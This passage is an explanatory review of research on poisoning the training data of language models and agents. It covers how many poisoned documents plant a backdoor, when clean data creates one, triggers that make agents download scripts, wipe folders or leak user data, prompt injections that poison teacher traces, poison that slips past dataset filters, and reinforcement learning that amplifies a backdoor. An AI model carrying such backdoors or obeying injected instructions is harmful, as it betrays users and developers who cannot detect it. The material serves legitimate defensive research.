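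The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on how much of a model's training corpus comes from it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 4.3% for one open corpus, so an attacker could poison up to about 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to pretrain Olmo 3. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect only about 0.004% of all documents in the collection.

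Graf and colleagues therefore studied comments that the public can leave on other people's websites. They posted nothing. They took pages from a recent public web crawl, replaced real comments with their own text offline, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page puts poison into the corpus is therefore

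$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Only 7.2% of pages passed the filters even with their original comments, so most rejections had little to do with the poison. Advertisements didn't work at all because the page source that the crawler stores doesn't include their text.

The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. It ignores spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page, and it covers only one developer's filters. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is more than all of Wikipedia, but an attacker would reach this figure only by trying every page in the crawl. The planted comments also averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the experiments described below. Some developers have a language model rewrite web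 text before training. In one test, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages, and found one such page in FineWeb, a large public pretraining dataset. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. The crawl contained 34 maze pages, and the researchers' reproduction of the filters let through 3%, so they expected about one page to pass. The paper also found that text from published poisoning attacks passed such filters about as often as comparable clean text.

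### Four attacks at a fixed rate

Zhang and colleagues tested what poison does once it is in the corpus. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. The poison consisted of chats between a user and an assistant. Since an attacker can't know which chat format the victim will use, the researchers wrote the poison in the formats of five existing assistants and used a different format in post-training.

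| Attack | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Prompt theft | Repeats its confidential prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written extraction request did, except in the smallest model |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No more unsafe answers than a clean model |
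| Belief manipulation | Prefers one product, or states a false fact | No | Shifted consistently towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks persisted. Two of these were backdoors, and the third, belief manipulation, has no trigger. When the trigger was absent from the prompt, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote text as fluent as a clean model's.

Because the models couldn't reliably produce the harmful answers even before safety training, the failed jailbreak is not evidence that safety training removes backdoors. They often responded to the trigger with repetitive nonsense, so the poison had changed their behaviour without teaching them to answer coherently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak needs more poison or a more capable model.

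When the poisoning rate was lowered, the gibberish attack still clearly worked after post-training at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether attacking a larger corpus would require poisoning the same share of it or the same number of tokens.

### The same 250 documents at every size

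Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

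The payload was again gibberish. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. When it worked, perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, far above the threshold of 50. The minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested no numbers in that range.

As in the Olmo 3 example, the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. For the smallest and largest models, the poisoning rates were

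$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} = 0.0035\%, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The last column of the next table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack depended on keeping the smallest model's rate:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Rate with 250 documents | Documents for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
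| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length to reach the 0.1% rate used in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic, which took part in the study, calls measuring poison as a percentage unrealistic because it leads researchers to test amounts that would probably never exist.

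Larger models in this experiment were also trained on more clean text, so they may have made up for the dilution by learning faster from each poisoned document. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model, and the backdoor still worked about equally well. However, these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean text.

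The earlier results are consistent with a fixed count. The attack here worked with 420,000 poisoned tokens. For Zhang and colleagues, 100,000 were too few and one million were enough, although their backdoor also had to survive post-training. Bouaziz and colleagues also used fewer than 500,000 poisoned tokens for their largest model.

In Graf and colleagues' training runs, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects on two models of different sizes, though they didn't make this comparison themselves. Their poison praised one company or vaccine over a competitor, and they measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to sentences favouring the attacker's choice. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% poison on about 284,000.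 The preference for the attacker's choice rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 points in the larger one, even though the larger model's training data contained eleven times as much text.

### Another payload, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Because pretraining from scratch for each test would have cost too much, they resumed training from published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and public training data. They varied how often a batch (the group of examples used for one weight update) contained poison, and how much of that batch was poisoned.

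At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack took more examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and 500 poisoned examples in one batch still produce only one step. This would hardly matter for poisoned examples scattered over the web, since they would rarely end up in the same batch.

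They also inserted fully poisoned batches about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and near the end. At a fixed learning rate, four batches were enough at each point, so a model already trained on a lot of clean text was no harder to poison. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, so 250 isn't a constant that applies to every backdoor, even if the number needed for a particular backdoor stays fairly stable as the corpus grows.

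Fine-tuning gave a similar result over a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

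For this last experiment, a computer search for simple formulas found that

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

fits the results well, where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. An attacker who wants a success rate of 80% needs $0.9^{\beta} = \ln 1.25 / \ln(n/2)$. When $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the required $\beta$ grows by about 17%. The formula is useful only for this trend. With the coefficients as printed it gives counts of 32 and 37, below the observed 50 to 90, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data.

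The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Why the count could matter more than the rate

As with rare trigger words in BERT, clean text that lacks the trigger does little to weaken the backdoor during training. If clean text had no effect on the model's response to the trigger, the backdoor's strength would depend only on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

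In practice, clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, and a simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that each poisoned document adds 1 to the strength of the backdoor, and that each training step removes a small fraction $\delta$ of whatever strength there is. If $N$ poisoned documents are spread evenly over $T$ steps, the strength at the end is about

$$s = N\,\frac{1 - e^{-\delta T}}{\delta T}$$

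Let $N = 250$, and compare a short training run with one 20 times as long:

| Forgetting over the short run ($\delta T$) | Strength after the short run | Strength after the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 250 | 248 |
| 0.1 | 238 | 108 |

If the model forgets very slowly, the extra clean text makes almost no difference and only the number of poisoned documents matters, but if it forgets faster, the long run loses more than half of the backdoor and the attacker needs more poisoned documents. The nearly constant number was therefore found only for these models and corpora, and it may not hold in longer runs. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as the largest model here.

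Larger models may partly compensate for the longer run by learning more from each document, as Bowen and colleagues found for harmful fine-tuning data.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* concludes that the success of Phantom Transfer, the fine-tuning attack that gets past dataset screening, depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough for the full effect.

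### What later training does

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each drop of the same size took more steps than the one before. The speed also depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among backdoors whose success rates had started near 100%. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. Three such mixtures were too few to establish how mixing affects the speed.

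Early poisoning gives the attacker an advantage. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this but left much of the backdoor in place, so the backdoor became harder to discover by accident.

Post-training was more effective against the German backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This lowered the attack success rate almost to zero on Pythia, and about 100 examples brought it below 30% on the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models. But the training penalised the payload, German answers to German questions, and a developer who doesn't know the payload may have no examples that train against it. The training also used a fairly small dataset and no reinforcement learning.

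Souly and colleagues didn't post-train their 72 gibberish models, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, from poisoned web text to a finished assistant. Zhang and colleagues showed that a gibberish backdoor can persist through fine-tuning and DPO, but they used at least one million poisoned tokens, equivalent to about 600 of Souly's documents. Neither group tested whether 250 documents would be enough for a backdoor that survives post-training.

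The evidence is mixed on whether false beliefs survive post-training. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of the attacker's influence, and more of it in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the shift in preference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar kind of poison still had a consistent effect on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, which might explain the difference.

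The other major uncertainty is how the payload affects the amount of poisoned text needed. A model can easily learn to output random tokens after a trigger, which requires no knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't produce a working jailbreak with 100 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as hidden actions by agents, need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues later planted such actions through pretraining text.

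### When clean data creates the backdoor

In all these experiments, clean data either weakened a backdoor or had little effect. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. The title refers to the belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when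 the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

That a model can pick up a habit from another model's number lists is strange in itself. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it works only when both models start from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found the effect of clean data in three other settings too:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data |
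|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for Michael | Number lists for others | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names for Michael | Current bird names for others | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading, after a prompt inviting this | Normal answers after a normal prompt | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
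| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | The same digits without the patch, correctly labelled | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment is the most relevant to safety, but it had the smallest effect, and even an untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The training set was always 970 examples, so the mixture that produced the higher rate of misaligned answers had only 194 poisoned examples, compared with 970 when every example was poisoned.

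Extra training doesn't explain the German result. When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture received, it still never answered in German. When they used 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

The backdoor worked only when the clean data resembled the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German answers stayed at 0%. Replacing only half of the lists weakened the backdoor without removing it. The backdoor also failed to form when the researchers deleted the trigger names from all the examples.

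### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example involves continuing a list and contains the name Michael, and either feature could account for the German habit. These examples alone don't show which one matters. Training tends to produce whichever association requires the smaller change to the model's weights. The task takes up the whole prompt and the answer, while the name is a single word, so the habit is much easier to attach to the task.

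Write $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ for how much of the habit the model attaches to each feature, where 1 is all of it. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, training minimises on average

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where the model should show the whole habit, and the second is the error on clean examples, where it should show none of it. The last two terms penalise changes to the model. The penalty is larger for changing its response to the name, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. The researchers use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration.

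Without clean data, the penalty is 50 for attaching the whole habit to the task and 1,500 for attaching it to the name. The best solution attaches about 97% of the habit to the task and 3% to the name. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so the model answers in English even though it has learned something from the poison.

Now add 100,000 clean lists. They contain the task without the habit, so attaching the whole habit to the task would cost 100,050 instead of 50. The name is suddenly the cheaper explanation, and the habit moves there. The solution for the name is

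$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With the constants above, it gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity $q$ | Share attached to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
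| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

These shares follow the pattern of the experiments, though they don't predict how often a model will answer in German. Adding only more poison has almost no effect, adding similar clean data helps a great deal, and adding unrelated data doesn't help. A very small number of poisoned examples isn't enough, whatever else is in the training set. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples in the experiment.

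Measurements of the models' internal states support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues first found the direction in which the model's internal state moves when someone tells it to answer in German. Training only on poisoned lists moved the state slightly in this direction for every name, but not enough to change the model's answers. Training on the mixture moved it six times as far for Michael, and hardly at all for other names.

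The regression does not explain several results. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. For a dataset of fixed size with closely matched clean examples, the formula predicts the strongest effect at a poisoning rate of 50%, but in the main experiment the effect was strongest at 30%. Training with a simpler optimiser than usual never produced the German backdoor. Clean data also stopped helping when the poisoning rate was so low that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average.

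### How the two findings fit together

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly matters, while Clarke and colleagues found that it can decide whether there is a backdoor at all. The regression suggests how both could be right. When $n_c$ is very large, the last term in the denominator disappears and leaves

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p}$$

which depends only on the poison count. A pretraining corpus contains an enormous amount of ordinary text that resembles the poisoned documents but lacks the trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues pretrained probably always had all the contrast they needed, so adding more made no difference. A fine-tuning dataset can be small or uniform enough to lack that contrast. Nobody has tested this account in pretraining, and Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models, trained almost entirely through adapters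 on data they had built for the purpose.

The two kinds of test also differed in how far the backdoor had to generalize. Souly and colleagues checked for it in text much like the text they had poisoned, whereas the German habit had to carry over from number lists to conversation. In the digit experiment, the poison alone made the network misread patched digits from 0 to 4, and adding clean data extended the backdoor to digits the researchers had never poisoned. When poison has a strong general effect on its own, clean data may mainly restrict that effect. For example, training on risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned on all kinds of prompts, and adding a trigger and clean data limited the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

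This makes it harder for developers to test outside data. Before mixing a suspicious dataset with the rest, they might fine-tune a small model on it and look for bad behaviour, but that test would have found nothing in the number-list experiment. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before combining sources, developers remove templates, tags and other marks that identify where examples came from, so that a model has less to use as a trigger. They haven't tested whether this works.

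## Backdoors that make agents act

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor that makes an agent take hidden actions requires more poisoned text than one that makes a model produce gibberish. This matters because an agent runs the commands it writes, so a backdoor can delete files or send passwords to an attacker before anyone reads the output.

### Poisoned code suggestions

In earlier attacks on programming models, a person still had to accept the bad code. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) poisoned code-completion models so that they suggested insecure settings, such as a weak encryption mode. The poisoned files contained the insecure code, so a scanner could find them.

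*TrojanPuzzle*, by Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024), hides the insecure code by replacing its most telling word with a different random word in each poisoned copy. The random word also appears in the trigger text nearby, so the model learns to copy a word from the trigger into the code. If the trigger later contains the word that was replaced, the model writes the insecure line, even though no poisoned file contained the full line. According to BleepingComputer, this gets past static detection and cleaning tools that look for known signatures.

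A recent attack, *Poison with Style*, uses a programmer's coding style as the trigger. For one type of flaw, the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when the surrounding code had that style. Their scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5%.

### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues studied agents that answer a request with a command for the computer to run. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, which changes the attack without changing the model's weights.

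The attacker could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing about the model, its chat format or its later training. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in that order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above average. Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 processors, while all its post-training took about 17 hours on at most eight, so retraining without the poison would mean repeating the stage that used the most compute.

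The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first demonstrates the behaviour in an invented conversation, where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. These conversations resemble the chats that Zhang and colleagues used, and their formats again differ from the victim's. The second states the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a changelog, forum answer or manual page that mentions which command belongs with the trigger. A language model wrote these documents on thousands of technical topics, so that the rule was the only thing they had in common.

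There were also two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to get to the agent, perhaps through a web page it reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The test used paths that did not appear in any of the poisoned documents.

### One try and 32 tries

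For each of about 1,000 test prompts, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the payload. The table gives these success rates after all post-training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, with the rate for a single answer in brackets. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
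|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | File path | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| State the rule | Rare string | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Demonstrate it | File path | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Demonstrate it | Rare string | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The researchers justify the 32 tries by pointing out that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But a single request gives the attacker only one try, which succeeds about half the time in the attacker's best case and less than once in 50 with a rare string.

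The two rates together also show that success depends heavily on the prompt. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance on each try, 32 tries would produce at least one success for

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of prompts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so most prompts never activated the backdoor while a few did so fairly often. Repeating one request therefore helps the attacker less than the formula suggests. An attacker whose trigger appears in 32 different requests would have roughly the 44% chance.

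This backdoor worked much more often after post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the chat format, to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and GRPO hardly changed it. In one of the three runs, the rate before fine-tuning was only 1.3%, so a developer who tested the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor. Ordinary performance tests wouldn't have revealed it either, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

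Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, whereas statements teach a belief that nothing in post-training contradicts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The demonstrations also used the wrong chat formats, which may have made them harder to transfer.

The comparison between triggers is less clear than the one between documents. The prompts with the rare string were routine tasks such as searching files, and the researchers had removed any that asked for a download or installation. The prompts with file paths were setup requests, where running a remote script is fairly natural. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

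This is harder to settle because the researchers report no test of the setup requests without the company's name in the path. The poison was clearly responsible for the payload, since clean models never produced it. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the routine tasks without the rare string. Paths from the poisoned documents and new paths worked equally well, which the researchers take as evidence that the model learned the general pattern. But the same result would occur if the model had partly learned to run the payload whenever somebody asked for a setup.

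Larger models were more vulnerable on average in every row where the attack worked at all. With the file-path trigger, however, the success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs. It is unclear whether the trend continues in the models companies deploy, because only three sizes were tested and the largest is small by current standards.

### Smaller amounts of poison

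The researchers reduced the poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, using stated rules and the rare string. They trained one model at each rate:

| Documents | Poisoning rate | Success in 32 tries | Success in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest rate, the payload appeared in about 22 of 32,000 answers, which came from 14 of the 1,000 prompts. It never appeared when the prompts lacked the trigger, so the effect is probably real. The success rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, but that difference is probably noise.

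Five further runs with 250 documents, spread over the three model sizes and both triggers, never produced the payload. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough, because the two experiments tested different things. Souly and colleagues used a gibberish payload and measured the rise in perplexity straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues required one exact command from a model that had since gone through three stages of clean training. The documents also differed in length. At 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents average 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poisoned text in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The run with 2,500 documents is the closest match to that experiment in tokens.

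The results don't show whether the success of this payload depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. In a separate run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens produced a success rate of 20.8% with the rare string. With 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the average was 4.0%. The extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor, or the single run's rate may have been unusually high by chance.

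### Poisoned traces and environments

An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data needs far fewer poisoned examples. Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step. They may collect these by running a stronger "teacher" model on many tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces for a simulated retail help desk and a web-browsing agent. The payload sent the user's details or goals to the attacker's server.

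On the help-desk tasks, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with 100 poisoned traces among about 4,000 clean ones. The rate fell to 1.0% with 80 poisoned traces and to zero with 40. A developer who removes a fifth of the poisoned traces could therefore in principle defeat the attack, but removing slightly fewer might achieve nothing. The attack on the web agent needed at least 225 poisoned examples to succeed at all. In both settings, the poisoned agents performed their tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

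Boisvert and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer downloads a backdoored agent and fine-tunes it on clean data. On the help-desk tasks, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On the web tasks, it stayed at 100% even when the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data. These backdoors were strong because the attacker had used poisoning rates of 50% and 25%.

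Their third attack requires no access to the traces. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or in the output of a software tool, and the teacher model follows them while collecting data. This is an ordinary prompt injection, but the developer records the result as an example of good work and trains a smaller model to imitate it. For the web tasks, the poisoned traces first had to pass checks by two other models. One described what the agent had done, and the other rated its quality.

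After training on these traces, the smaller help-desk agent obeyed the hidden instructions in every test, up from 17% before training, and the web agent obeyed them in 91.65%, up from 41%. The trigger is the injected text itself rather than a harmless phrase, so the attack makes an existing weakness much worse. Part of the increase might come from the agents getting better at using their tools, because the comparison was with untrained models rather than models trained on clean traces.

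Screening the data didn't solve the problem. The best of four filtering models caught 69.3% of the poisoned web traces, but that would leave more than 370 of 1,242, well above the 225 that were enough for the attack to work in the earlier test. On the help-desk data, the filter that caught the most poison found only 20.8% of it and flagged half of the clean traces, apparently because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

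The choice of trigger also mattered. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a trigger of about 100 tokens of normal page text succeeded 98.2% of the time, while random codes of the same length succeeded only 8.4% of the time. A long random string seems to be harder to learn, which may also partly explain why the rare string did so badly in the pretraining experiment.

### A coding agent from a stranger

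In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and downloaded model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on a detailed experiment, reported in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

The attacker fine-tunes an open model on programming traces and publishes it as an improved version. Victims run it in an agent harness, the software that gives a model tools, executes the actions it chooses and shows it the results. The trigger arrives in a tool's output, such as the contents of a file. The payload is a properly formed tool call, which the harness runs like any other. The researchers tested calls that wiped the working folder, leaked every command the user typed, or let the attacker connect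 to the computer.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean traces and a varying number of poisoned ones. For each poisoned trace, they added a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to tool output in general. They calculated the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned traces divided by the number of original clean traces, so at a rate of 50%, a quarter of the full training set was poisoned. At rates of 10% or less, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar software projects, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. On unfamiliar projects, it worked in 32.7% to 63.4% of cases at a rate of 25%, and in 84.1% to 94.8% at a rate of 50%.

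This is far more than the 100 traces in the help-desk test, probably because the behaviour had to generalise further. The help-desk agent faced new tasks, but in the same simulated shop.

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attack depended on this. When the poisoned traces included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger, the attack succeeded on unfamiliar projects 94.8% of the time with the smaller model and 84.1% with the larger. Without that reasoning, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. A defender could therefore find evidence of the backdoor by reading the agent's reasoning. This would not work on the distilled sleeper agents, which kept their backdoors without writing any.

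Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at programming, so Syros and colleagues tried to repair them with a short run of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On a benchmark of real software problems, the smaller model's score had fallen from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the repair raised it to 40.9%. The larger model's score had fallen from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there after the repair, coming close to the original only when the researchers excluded tasks that ran out of time. A victim who tested the larger model on that benchmark would see a clear loss. The repair hardly changed the backdoors' success rates, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger.

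An attacker can't choose the victim's harness, and the backdoor's success depended on it. The researchers planted the backdoor with traces from Claude Code. In one test, the backdoor succeeded on the two models in 97.0% and 91.0% of cases in Claude Code, compared with 74.0% and 77.0% in a harness called Pi, and 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex.

### Clean training that rewards the backdoor

In these experiments, reinforcement learning on clean tasks left the backdoor largely unchanged. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found a case where such training made a nearly invisible behaviour common. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in which the model sends the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply. The server returned correct answers, so contacting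 it earned a higher reward than answering without it.

GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer $g$ earns reward $r_g$ and the group's average is $\bar r$, the answer's advantage is

$$\hat A_g = r_g - \bar r$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, that the model alone is right 44% of the time, about where one of the Qwen runs began, and that the server is always right. If a share $q$ of answers use the server, the average reward is $q + 0.44(1-q)$. An answer from the server then has an average advantage of $0.56(1-q)$, and one without it has $-0.56q$.

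In a simple version of such training, the push towards using the server is proportional to $0.56\,q(1-q)$. This is about 0.0006 at $q = 0.1\%$ and 0.14 at $q = 50\%$, which is 250 times as large. The behaviour should therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If the model never contacts the server, training has nothing to reinforce. Poisoned reward models faced the same obstacle when the assistant never produced the harmful answer.

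Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of answers. Qwen's rate on the training questions stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Claude's reached about 98% in the main run and 40% to 65% in three repetitions. The behaviour was less common on other question sets, at about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude. A second Qwen model, with less poison in its fine-tuning data, had not developed the behaviour after 600 steps.

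The evidence for the mechanism is good, but slightly less neat than Lai and colleagues present it. They report that answers from the server began to earn a higher advantage around step 80, before the behaviour spread. But if no answer used the server until after step 144, there was nothing to compare at step 80, so one of these figures must be approximate. Another run is more convincing. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, which would look to the developer like very successful training, while the share of answers using the server rose from 2% to 97%.

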